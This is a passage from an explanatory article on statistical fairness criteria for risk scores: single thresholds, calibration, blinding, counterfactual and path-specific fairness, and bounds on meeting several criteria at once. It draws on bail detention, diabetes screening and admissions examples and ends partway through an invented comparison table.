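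They split the data at random 100 times. Each time, they used 70% of the defendants to train the model and set the thresholds, and the other 30% to measure the results. These are the averages, compared with a single threshold:

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
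| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

A defendant is "low risk" if the single threshold would have released them, even if they are just below it. The court detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, 51 of those 300 are low risk, and 51 riskier people go free in their place. The rise in crime is a percentage of the violent crime that released defendants commit under the single threshold.

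The single threshold produces a large racial disparity. It detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of those who are black and 14% of those who are white. Closing this 18-point gap completely leads to the estimated 7% rise in violent crime.

These estimates are rough. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give no margins of error, and they count arrests rather than crimes. The percentages also depend on detaining 30% of defendants. But the direction of the effect is not in doubt, because any departure from the single threshold that keeps the number of detainees fixed releases some riskier people and detains less risky ones in their place.

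Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear what policymakers should do, but they see one advantage in a single threshold. With separate thresholds, a black defendant may be free while an equally risky white defendant is in jail, and American courts would probably subject such a policy to their strictest form of review. They also suggest ways to reduce the harm of false positives while keeping one threshold. A court could raise the threshold for everyone, collect better data, or require risky defendants to accept community supervision instead of jailing them.

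In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that equal rates can harm both groups. They assume that c is 0.25 and estimate that the best thresholds for equal false positive rates in Broward County are 0.31 for black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, evidently by mistake, since that would widen the gap in false positive rates, and Corbett-Davies and Goel later describe the threshold for white defendants as too strict.) The court would detain white defendants with risks between 0.17 and 0.25, even though the cost of detaining them exceeds the benefit. It would release black defendants with risks between 0.25 and 0.31, and since most victims of violent crime know the offender, the victims of any violent crimes these defendants committed would mostly be in their own communities.

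The second half of this argument concerns only the total effect on each community. About 70% of the black defendants whom the court releases would not commit a violent crime, and they gain their freedom. Releasing the whole group harms black communities overall only if 0.25 is the right value for the harm of detaining them.

### Equal rates through worse information

Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates would encourage developers to collect better data on a group with a higher false positive rate. This assumes that the higher rate shows the tool has poorer information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this idea on the Broward data using the *AUC*, or area under the curve, a common measure of how well scores separate people who reoffend from people who do not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scores higher than a randomly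 chosen person who does not. Perfect scores have an AUC of 1, and uninformative scores have an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer information could not explain the higher false positive rate for black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the scores for black defendants less informative. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average risk. As the scores moved towards the average, fewer black defendants were above the threshold of 0.25, and their false positive rate fell. The two groups' rates matched when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. The black defendants still detained at that point were those who happened to be in a set with an average risk above the threshold, rather than the riskiest.

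This shows that a developer can equalize false positive rates by discarding information. It is weaker evidence against equalized odds, which also requires equal false negative rates. A court using scores that are barely better than chance identifies few reoffenders for a given number of false positives. With equal false positive rates, the court would almost certainly miss a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, so its decisions would still violate equalized odds.

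### Screening for diabetes

Detention decisions weigh the interests of defendants against those of potential victims. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues use diabetes screening as an example without that conflict, because the patient receives the benefit of early treatment and also bears most of the cost of the blood test. The best risk threshold for screening is the cost of the test divided by the benefit of treatment. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should screen everyone with a risk of at least 2%.

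Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues used age, body mass index and race to estimate diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults in a national health survey. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had diabetes. The researchers used a risk threshold of 1.5%, which Aggarwal and colleagues had recommended in 2022.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Screened with a threshold of 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
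| Screened among people without diabetes | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold that would screen 75% of the group | 2.2% | 1% |

To satisfy demographic parity with the thresholds in the last row, doctors would stop screening Asian Americans with risks between 1.5% and 2.2%, who would benefit from a test. They would start screening White Americans with risks between 1% and 1.5%, for whom a test is not worthwhile. These changes would make both sets of patients worse off without helping anyone else.

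These thresholds are only an illustration, and others would reach parity with less loss of utility. Because White Americans greatly outnumber Asian Americans, the smallest loss would come from keeping the threshold for White Americans close to 1.5% and raising the threshold for Asian Americans well above 2.2%, so most of the distortion would fall on the minority.

The example is a strong argument against requiring equal screening rates, but it applies only partly to detention. A patient whose risk is above the threshold wants to be screened, while no defendant wants to be detained. Equal rates also harm the higher-risk group in screening, by taking a benefit from Asian Americans, who need it more often, but help the higher-risk group in detention, by relieving black defendants of a burden.

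Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern as in screening when they simulated a hospital programme for patients with complex needs. The programme had room for 2% of nearly 50,000 patients, and the simulation used synthetic data that closely resemble real records. Selecting the patients most likely to have high medical costs reached 758 patients who did have high costs and enrolled 205 Black patients. Equalizing false negative rates between Black and White patients reduced these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients had high costs more often, so equalizing the rates required a higher threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had high costs less often, and the same criterion increased the number of Black patients in the programme.

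### One cost for everyone

Immediate utility uses the same cost of detention, c, for every defendant and counts all violent crimes as equally bad. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. They give the example of a defendant who is the only person caring for her children, and note that detaining her has a higher social cost than detaining most defendants. They say the formal results would be much the same if costs varied. In the 2023 version, the best rule is to act whenever the expected benefit for the individual is positive.

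The most useful rule need not use a single threshold on risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white defendants, which could justify different thresholds. Any pair of thresholds is best for some pair of values for the harm of detention in each group. A court that judged detention to be as harmful as 0.31 crimes for black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants would choose the thresholds that equalize false positive rates in Broward County, without any fairness constraint. The claim that these thresholds waste utility therefore depends on the judgement that detention is equally harmful for both groups.

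This does not justify equal rates as a general principle, because the harms one would have to assume to justify them depend on the groups' risk distributions. If black defendants' average risk fell next year, equal false positive rates would require new thresholds, though the harm of detaining someone with a given risk might not have changed. Someone who thinks detention is more harmful for one group has a reason to set a higher threshold for that group, but can't assume that threshold will produce equal rates.

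### Estimated risk

The theorems are about true risk, but courts have only estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel state that a single threshold gives the best decision for each person if the harms of each decision are the same for everyone and the estimates equal the true risks.

The argument can still hold when the court has less information about each person. If a score has probability calibration in every group, it equals a person's true risk given only their score and group, so Theorem 3.2 applies to rules that use only those two facts. But if a score of 0.25 means a risk of 0.2 in one group and 0.3 in another, as can happen with diabetes models that ignore race, a single threshold on the score applies different standards to the two groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also concede that a factor such as stable housing may predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white people.

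Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure how far a rule departs from the ideal of a single threshold on true risk. Their *degree of infra-marginality* is the share of people about whom the rule and the ideal disagree. They prove that this share differs from the rule's error rate by at most the ideal's error rate. This holds because when the two disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements lies between the difference and the sum of their error rates.

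Biswas and colleagues conclude that accurate rules differ little from the ideal rule. The theorem supports this only when outcomes are easy to predict. In one of their simulated datasets, most risks are near the threshold of 0.5, and even the ideal rule is wrong 38% of the time. For another rule with the same error rate, the theorem guarantees only that the two rules disagree about at most 76% of people.

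Nobody can calculate the measure without knowing people's true risks. Biswas and colleagues tested it on real data about incomes and medical spending, but they had to treat the estimates of a model that used all the available features as the true risks. They concede that infra-marginality "remains a theoretical concept" where past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. For example, a court learns whether released defendants reoffend but not whether detained defendants would have, and a bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid.

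### Long-term effects and disputed goals

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure of utility "immediate" because it ignores long-term effects. They concede that it may be a poor measure of a rule's eventual costs and benefits. For example, lending more readily to minorities might distribute wealth more productively in the long run and counteract past underinvestment in their communities. They also concede that some decisions are about groups as a whole. A university may want a class with varied perspectives, so the value of admitting one student depends on who else gets in.

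These concessions affect the case for giving every group the same threshold more than the case for using a threshold within each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves, for a model of lending, that once a bank has decided how many members of a group will receive loans, lending to those with the highest scores is best for both the bank and the group. In that model, concern for the future may change how many loans each group receives, but the loans still go to the group's highest-scoring members.

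Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also accept that equal rates are easier to defend when places are limited and people disagree about goals. Suppose a college can admit a quarter of its applicants. Everyone on the committee wants both well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but members disagree about how to balance these aims. A policy is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other possible policy does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. Under fairly general assumptions, every policy on the frontier has a threshold for each group.

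With two groups, the college chooses two thresholds. Filling the available places is one condition on them, and demographic parity or equal false positive rates can supply a second. Two thresholds can meet two conditions, so a policy that satisfies either criterion can be on the frontier, and reasonable members of the committee might prefer it. Equalized odds brings the total to three conditions, which two thresholds usually can't meet. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution, any policy that satisfies equalized odds is off the frontier, so the college could admit a class that is both better prepared and more diverse.

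## Why calibration, ignoring group membership and causal rules also fall short

A decision-maker who gives up on equal rates could instead require calibrated scores, leave group membership out of the model, or try to remove all effects of group membership from decisions. These criteria avoid some of the problems with equal rates but have problems of their own.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

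Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant without appearing to discriminate. He detains anyone with a risk score of at least 30%, whatever their race. In each group, 20% of defendants reoffend. He uses arrest records and other information to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but he ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. With 100 defendants in each group, the numbers might be:

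| Score | Black defendants | Reoffend | White defendants | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 0 | – |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 0 | – |

Both sets of scores even satisfy probability calibration, yet the official detains 25 black defendants and no white ones. If white defendants' risks vary as black defendants' do, 25 white defendants have a 40% risk and go free only because the official ignored their records.

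Calibration compares people with the same score, and 20% is the only score that occurs in both groups. The false positive rates, 19% for black defendants and 0% for white defendants, would alert an auditor. But the same rates would occur if the official had no useful information about white defendants and had done his best. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know what information the official had and how he used it.

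Anyone can produce such scores by adding random noise to the data on one group and refitting the model. Like merging people with different risks, this moves the group's scores towards its average but leaves them calibrated. Fewer people then score above the threshold if the average is below it, and more do if the average is above it.

*Redlining*, which is now illegal, worked in the second way. American lenders refused loans based on coarse information, usually the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. In the area where most of its black applicants live, half of the applicants have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 25%. If the bank looks only at ZIP codes, it gives everyone in the area a score of 15% and refuses them all. As long as black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The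 bank loses money by turning away good borrowers. Economists call giving up profit to avoid dealing with a group *taste-based discrimination*.

Carelessness can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues trained a diabetes model on inaccurate ages and body mass indexes for Asian patients. The model put 97% of these patients above the screening threshold of 1.5%, compared with 81% with accurate data, because the group's average risk of 11% is far above the threshold. The scores were still calibrated. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues said there was no evidence that any organisation had deliberately ignored relevant information. But their own model for Broward County separated reoffenders from others slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, so COMPAS had not used all the available information.

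Sorting people into a few broad categories creates another opportunity. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that calibrated categories can hide different thresholds for different groups, as in this invented example:

| Label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 60 people at 10% | 50 people at 5%, 10 at 35% |
| High risk | 20 people at 30%, 20 at 50% | 40 people at 40% |

In both group A and group B, 10% of people labelled low risk reoffend and 40% of those labelled high risk do, so the labels are calibrated. If a court detains everyone labelled high risk, it detains some members of group A with a 30% risk of reoffending and releases some members of group B with a 35% risk. A single cut-off of 33% would treat people with the same risk alike, but the labels would no longer be calibrated, because 50% of the high-risk people in group A would reoffend, compared with 39% in group B.

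The weaker form of calibration does not require scores to rise with risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk is calibrated, though it ranks people in reverse order of risk.

### Leaving group membership out

*Blinding* requires that two people who differ only in group membership receive the same decision. Developers usually achieve this by leaving race or sex out of the model. Blinding does not prevent deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of literacy tests, which officials in the United States used until the 1960s, without mentioning race, to keep African Americans from voting. More surprisingly, blinding can cause a decision-maker to treat groups unequally.

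COMPAS scores are calibrated by race but not by sex. COMPAS does not take account of sex, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point gap held across the scale. These percentages come from the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The 2018 version gives under 50% for women and over 60% for men.

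If a court detains everyone with a score of at least 7, it will detain some women who are less risky than men it releases. By taking sex into account, the court could detain fewer people, especially women, and prevent as much crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges mentally reduce women's scores and that Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. The state's Supreme Court approved this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case, because it made the estimates more accurate. Loomis had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not decide whether using sex this way violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

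Race has a similar effect on diabetes screening. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than White Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that ignores race underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found that if doctors screen patients whose estimated risk under such a model is at least 1.5%, they in effect screen Asian patients only above an actual risk of about 3%, and White patients above 1%. As with equal screening rates, doctors would miss some Asian patients who would benefit from a test and needlessly test some White patients.

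Theorem 10 in the 2023 paper states the general result. Let r be a person's true risk and ρ the risk estimated from everything except group membership. The theorem assumes that

- the best threshold, t, is strictly between 0 and 1
- both r and ρ have densities that are positive near t
- among people with the same ρ, the variance of r is always greater than some fixed positive number.

Under these assumptions, no blind rule has the highest utility. People for whom ρ is very close to t have true risks that average about t but vary, so some people whose records differ only in group membership must have risks on opposite sides of t. The best rule treats them differently, which a blind rule cannot do. This argument applies only to people near the threshold, so a blind rule might lose no utility if group membership affected only risks far below t.

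The theorem does not quantify the lost utility, and Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues note that the loss can be smaller than one might expect. One reason may be that mistakes near the threshold lose little utility. A screening threshold of 1.5% implies that treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. Failing to screen someone with a 2.5% risk then loses a net benefit equal to two thirds of the cost of a test, and screening someone with a 1.2% risk wastes a fifth of that cost.

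Calibration and ignoring group membership usually conflict, because a well-estimated model needs group membership to be calibrated. But a score that ignores group membership can be calibrated when that information would add almost nothing to the prediction. Adding race to the 2017 risk model for Broward County did not improve its AUC, and in the hospital data that Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues studied, a model that ignored race predicted high medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

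Corbett-Davies and Goel also see a tension between two common demands, that developers ignore race and sex and that they collect representative data. If race and sex add no information, a developer could in principle train an accurate model on white men alone. Representative data matter most when race and sex are informative, which is also when the case for including them in the model is strongest. Even when race and sex add no information, representative data help developers check the model and cover combinations of features that are rare among white men.

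Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues accept that blinding can be justified despite its drawbacks. Race-specific medical scores might encourage false claims about inherent differences between races. Sex-specific scores might reduce trust in the courts by suggesting that men and women face different standards. But blind scores can also impose different standards, as they did for women in Broward County. The law may also forbid using race or sex. A developer can then sometimes improve calibration by adding other information that explains the difference between the groups.

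### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Even if a college ignores race, race can affect admissions indirectly, for example by affecting people's schooling and hence their test scores. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017, aims to remove indirect effects as well. Take all applicants with the same observed characteristics, including their group. The share whom the college admits must equal the share whom it would have admitted if they had belonged to another group:

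E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

D(a′) is the decision a person would have received as a member of group a′. Belonging to that group might have changed their test score, so D(a′) is based on the score they would have had.

*Path-specific fairness* removes some effects of group membership and allows others. Suppose that group membership affects educational opportunities, which affect both how well prepared applicants are and how they score on a test. An admissions committee might think that preparation should count but that access to test coaching should not. To check one applicant, the committee would do the following:

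1. Keep her preparation as it is.
2. Replace her educational opportunities with those she would have had in another group.
3. Work out her test score from the new opportunities and the old preparation.
4. Apply the admissions rule to her actual group and the new score.

The rule is fair along this path if these changes leave the share of similar applicants admitted the same.

Both criteria require explaining what it would mean for someone to have belonged to another race. Some statisticians object that race has no causal effects because nobody can change it in an experiment. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by studying perceived race, for instance by changing the name on a job application. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that even if race is made up of many things, some of them may still be causes.

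### How counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues proved that counterfactual fairness can force a college to give every applicant the same chance of admission. The result is Theorem 11 in the 2023 paper. The proof relies on the fact that an average can equal the largest number in a set only if every number being averaged equals that largest number.

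Suppose test scores are low, medium or high, and the applicants with the best chance of admission are high scorers in group A, at 90%. If they had belonged to group B, 60% of them would have had high scores, 30% medium scores and 10% low scores. Write h, m and l for the chances of high, medium and low scorers in group B. Counterfactual fairness requires

0.6h + 0.3m + 0.1l = 0.9

No applicant has a chance of admission above 90%, so h, m and l must all be 90%. A low scorer in group A would have had a 90% chance in group B whatever her score there, so her actual chance must be 90% too. The same is true of everyone else in group A. If the college has places for only half of its applicants, everyone must have a chance of at most 50%.

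The theorem assumes that there are finitely many combinations of characteristics, that each one occurs, and that a person with any combination in one group could have had any other combination had they belonged to the other group. If some characteristics, such as age, are unaffected by group membership, the last assumption needs to hold only among people who share those characteristics, and the decision can depend only on them. A college that recorded age, race and test scores could then use only age to decide whom to admit.

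Nilforoshan and colleagues draw the same conclusion about path-specific fairness in the test-coaching example, but it is too strong. Under their definition, the final step uses the applicant's actual group, so a college could give everyone in group A a 40% chance of admission and everyone in group B a 60% chance, and changing test scores would make no difference. The averaging argument shows that scores cannot matter within a group, but the groups' chances can differ unless the criterion also covers the direct effect of group membership on the decision.

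The argument also fails if group membership changes everyone's score by the same amount. If belonging to group B lowers every applicant's score by 50 points, the college can admit members of group A who score at least 1,050 and members of group B who score at least 1,000. Each applicant would then get the same decision as a member of either group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways.

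Silva gives an example that shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a college rates applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so admitting everyone above a given rating satisfies demographic parity. Whether it satisfies counterfactual fairness depends on the correlation between the scores people would have as members of A and as members of B. If the correlation is 1, everyone's rating would be the same in either group, so the rule is counterfactually fair. If the correlation is positive but less than 1, an applicant with any score in one group could have had any score in the other, so by the averaging argument only a lottery is counterfactually fair.

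No experiment can reveal this correlation, because nobody can observe the same person's score in both groups. A college might therefore have to use a number nobody can measure to decide whether to admit the best applicants from each group or run a lottery. Silva accepts that counterfactual assumptions are generally untestable, and suggests researchers calculate the range of answers that fit the data instead of assuming one.

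### Policies that every committee member would reject

Most criteria leave a college more freedom than a lottery, but they may still make it worse off by its own standards. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a committee whose members all want more graduates and do not object to admitting more people from a disadvantaged group, which they call the target group. Each member values admitting an applicant at

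r(x) + λ if the applicant is in the target group, and r(x) otherwise

Here r(x) is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, and λ ≥ 0 measures how much the member values diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could, without adding places, adopt another policy that every member prefers.

Their main theorem, which is Theorem 17 in the 2023 paper, covers path-specific fairness and two other causal criteria:

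- *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- *Conditional principal fairness* compares applicants who are alike in a few chosen characteristics and in two further respects: whether they would graduate if admitted, and whether they would graduate, perhaps from another college, if rejected. Among such applicants, admission rates must be equal across groups.

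For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. The theorem allows other kinds of preferences, as long as all members agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room. It also assumes that every group can include applicants worth admitting, and that no noticeable share of applicants has exactly the same value. For conditional principal fairness, the chosen characteristics must have finitely many values, all of which can occur in every group. For path-specific fairness, the characteristics used for the comparison must also have finitely many values, at least two of which must occur in every group.

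Nilforoshan and colleagues say the theorem also covers counterfactual fairness, but the last condition excludes it. Counterfactual fairness compares applicants who share all observed characteristics, including their group, so no combination of those characteristics can occur in more than one group. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and uses the averaging argument instead.

The proof for counterfactual equalized odds uses the same fact as the proof for ordinary equalized odds, that two thresholds usually cannot meet three conditions. A policy without a threshold for each group is dominated because the college could replace some applicants with better ones from the same group, then give up some of the gain to admit more people from the target group. Even if two thresholds happen to meet all three conditions, moving a few applicants who would not graduate across a threshold makes the admission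 rates for such applicants unequal, without changing the thresholds or the rates for applicants who would graduate.

This theorem doesn't fully match the example that motivates it, because it treats the value of admitting someone with given characteristics as fixed while the distribution of outcomes varies. If the committee cares about test scores only because they predict graduation, changing the distribution of outcomes also changes the value of a score. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues say a proof for this case remains an open problem. They prove the result for counterfactual equalized odds when applicants' chances of graduating follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

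### The admissions simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belonged to the target group and had fewer educational opportunities on average. Under the simulation's equations, the average test score is 51 for this group and 60 for other applicants. If admitted, an applicant with average preparation has a 50% chance of graduating in the target group and a 73% chance in the other group. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the best policy for a committee member with λ = ¼, who values admitting someone from the target group a quarter as much as admitting someone who will graduate.

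All the policies were strongly Pareto dominated. Counterfactual fairness led to a lottery, which would admit about 16,700 people from the target group. By the simulation's equations, about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted would graduate. Admitting the half of each group with the top test scores would take as many people from the target group and produce between 38,000 and 39,000 graduates. The college could then replace some students from the other group with applicants from the target group, initially losing about one graduate for every five replacements, and still have more target-group students and more graduates than under the lottery.

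This lottery arises because the equations assume that opportunities and preparation reinforce each other's effect on test scores. Belonging to the target group therefore lowers some applicants' scores more than others'. Without this interaction, it would lower everyone's score by exactly 8 points. The college could then satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the threshold for the target group 8 points lower, and no other policy would be better for every committee member. Real test scores are unlikely to follow this simple pattern, but the example shows that the conflict comes from assumptions about how group membership affects individuals.

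Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They mapped all the policies that satisfied each criterion, not just the best policy for one committee member, and found that all of these policies were dominated.

Both simulations included *counterfactual predictive parity*, which requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated be equal across groups. This adds only one condition, so a policy can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated. But no policy can do both if the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' chances follow beta distributions of a similar form. With the same threshold for everyone, rejected applicants from the target group would be less likely to graduate than other rejected applicants. To equalize the shares, the college has to reject stronger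 applicants from the target group, which means setting a higher threshold for the group it wants to help.

### Replies from defenders of causal criteria

The claim that every committee member would reject these policies depends on the members caring only about who gets in and who graduates. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect admissions might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it. The theorem shows that following this principle has these drawbacks, but it doesn't give such a person a reason to abandon it.

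Silva, who helped to invent counterfactual fairness, was answering other critics, but several of his points apply here. He argues, for example, that the criterion restricts predictions but not decisions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of first-year grades and then use them alongside other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion directly to decisions, though they note that the literature often blurs predictions and decisions. Silva concedes that the abstract of the original paper blurred them too.

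The distinction weakens the Pareto dominance argument, since a college can combine fair predictions with other information to make a better decision. It does not weaken the averaging argument, which applies to any number calculated from an applicant's group and test score. If someone with any score in one group could have had any score in the other, a counterfactually fair prediction must be the same for everyone.

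Silva also argues that the criterion recognises merit that ordinary scores miss. Suppose two applicants both score 70, and one has a disability that makes studying harder. She would have scored 80 without it, while the other applicant would have scored 60 with it. A prediction that averages each applicant's two scores rates her at 75 and the other applicant at 65. This captures an appealing idea of fairness, but the college needs to know or assume what each applicant would have scored in the other circumstances.

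Silva's broadest objection is to treating existing outcomes as a fixed standard. A business owner may be more likely to default because local customers are prejudiced against her. He admits that a loan might not help her, since a fair prediction would not reduce her risk of default. He suggests that lenders could still screen out extreme cases, and that governments or charities could share the cost of failure, for example through tax incentives for banks. A university could make it easier for struggling students to transfer to a more suitable course.

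These proposals change the gains and losses from a decision, which a utility calculation can also include. If a public fund covers part of the loss from a default, for example, a bank can accept riskier borrowers without any fairness constraint. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise favour including a preference for diversity directly in the measure of utility and using causal methods to predict each policy's effects. They acknowledge that it is hard in practice to estimate these effects and to find out what people value.

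## How nearly the conflicting criteria can be met together

When base rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy probability calibration and both balance conditions, but a court might accept a score that comes close. How close a score can come depends on the gap in base rates and on how well the score separates people who have the outcome from those who do not.

### The smallest possible gap

Take two groups, a and b, with base rates p_a and p_b, and scores that have probability calibration in both. In group a, people with the outcome have an average score of y_a, and people without it have an average score of x_a. Let d_1 be the amount by which group a's average exceeds group b's among people with the outcome, and d_0 the same difference among people without it. As in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, each group's average score equals its base rate, so

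p_a = p_a·y_a + (1 − p_a)·x_a

p_b = p_b·(y_a − d_1) + (1 − p_b)·(x_a − d_0)

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

(p_a − p_b)(1 − (y_a − x_a)) = p_b·d_1 + (1 − p_b)·d_0

The difference y_a − x_a is the score's *separation* in group a. It is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The right-hand side is the average of the two gaps, weighted by the shares of group b with and without the outcome.

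In Broward County, the violent-crime rates are 21% for group a and 12% for group b. If the separation in group a is 0.15, reoffenders in that group score 0.33 on average and everyone else in it averages 0.18. The weighted gap is then 0.09 × 0.85, or about 0.077. If the score separates people equally well in group b, both gaps are 0.077.

A developer has some choice about how to divide the total between the two gaps. Closing the gap among reoffenders would leave a gap of 0.087 among people who do not reoffend. But no calibrated score can close that second gap, because the average score of people who do not reoffend is 0.18 in group a and cannot exceed the base rate of 0.12 in group b.

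Better prediction reduces the weighted gap, and a wider difference in base rates increases it:

| Base rates | Separation | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21% and 12% | 0.15 | 0.077 |
| 21% and 12% | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 51% and 39% | 0.15 | 0.102 |
| 51% and 39% | 0.50 | 0.060 |

For a calibrated score, separation equals the share of the variance in the outcome that the score explains. With base rates of 21% and 12%, reducing the weighted gap to 0.01 would require a separation of 0.89. Even a separation of 0.50 would be remarkable for predictions of crime.

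Better prediction may also leave the *ratio* between the groups unchanged. Under calibration, the average score of people without the outcome is the base rate times one minus the separation. If the separation is the same in both groups, this average is therefore 21/12, or 1.75, times as high in group a as in group b for any imperfect score.

### Bounds with tolerances

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if calibration and both balance conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues prove a similar result in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). Both papers use multiplicative tolerances, so they allow quantities to differ by a percentage of their size. Matsui Smola and Smola use differences instead, which makes the bound easier to apply, and they also allow for miscalibration. Let ζ_a and ζ_b be the amounts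 by which each group's base rate exceeds its average score. The equation becomes

(p_a − p_b)(1 − (y_a − x_a)) = (ζ_a − ζ_b) + p_b·d_1 + (1 − p_b)·d_0

Both balance conditions can therefore hold exactly if the score is allowed to be miscalibrated. In the first example, they could hold if group a's average score were about 0.17 instead of 0.21 and group b's were about 0.16 instead of 0.12. The score would then understate group a's risk by nearly four percentage points and overstate group b's by as much.

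Matsui Smola and Smola also bound the error of a calibrated score that satisfies only a finite number of well-chosen criteria for equal error rates. With m criteria for each outcome, the average distance between score and outcome is at most 1/(√(m+1) × |p_a − p_b|). This bound is very loose. With base rates p_a = 21% and p_b = 12%, m must exceed 1,100 before the bound falls below the error from giving everyone in group a the score 0.21. The paper presents the bound as a result about rates of convergence, not as a way to certify a particular score.

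Another of their bounds, on demographic parity and equalized odds, is more informative. It sets a minimum for the total of two gaps between the groups. The first is the gap in the share flagged, and the second is the gap in the false positive rate or in the share of reoffenders caught, whichever is larger. The minimum is the gap in base rates multiplied by the tool's *signal*, which is the share of reoffenders it flags minus the share of other people it flags. At a threshold of 5, COMPAS had a signal of 0.27 for black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, so the minimum was about 3.5 percentage points, while the actual total was about 45 points.

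Someone willing to give up predictive parity and use different rules for different groups could have avoided most of that violation. Matsui Smola and Smola computed rules with a separate, partly random threshold for each group. On COMPAS data and two sets of income data, these rules reached the bound when they satisfied equalized odds exactly. Methods that try to remove group information from the data before training mostly did much worse, retaining less signal than the bound allows for the same amount of unfairness.

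### How many combinations come close

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) say in *The Possibility of Fairness* that organisations are usually content with approximately equal rates. They conclude that the impossibility theorems make the practical problem look worse than it is.

They begin with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Suppose each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by δ, which is at least 2γ. Of all the pairs of error rates a tool could have in the first group, the share compatible with these limits is

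4γ/δ − 4γ²/δ²

With a tolerance of 5 points, the share of pairs is 75% when the base rates differ by 20 points and 100% when they differ by 10. But these pairs include tools that are wrong about most people. Equal accuracy is also easy to add to equalized odds. For example, a tool that wrongly flags 20% of harmless people and misses 20% of reoffenders in both groups is 80% accurate in both, whatever the base rates.

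Predictive parity is harder to add. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it, so they counted by computer the combinations of rates, in whole percentage points, that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points. There were also more solutions at high predictive values than at low ones, which fits Elzayn and Goldin's finding that a more accurate score has less total unfairness to distribute.

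These are combinations of numbers, not models that anyone has built, but the count is right that a useful tool could come close on all three criteria. Here is an invented example with the base rates from Broward County:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffend | 42% | 27% |

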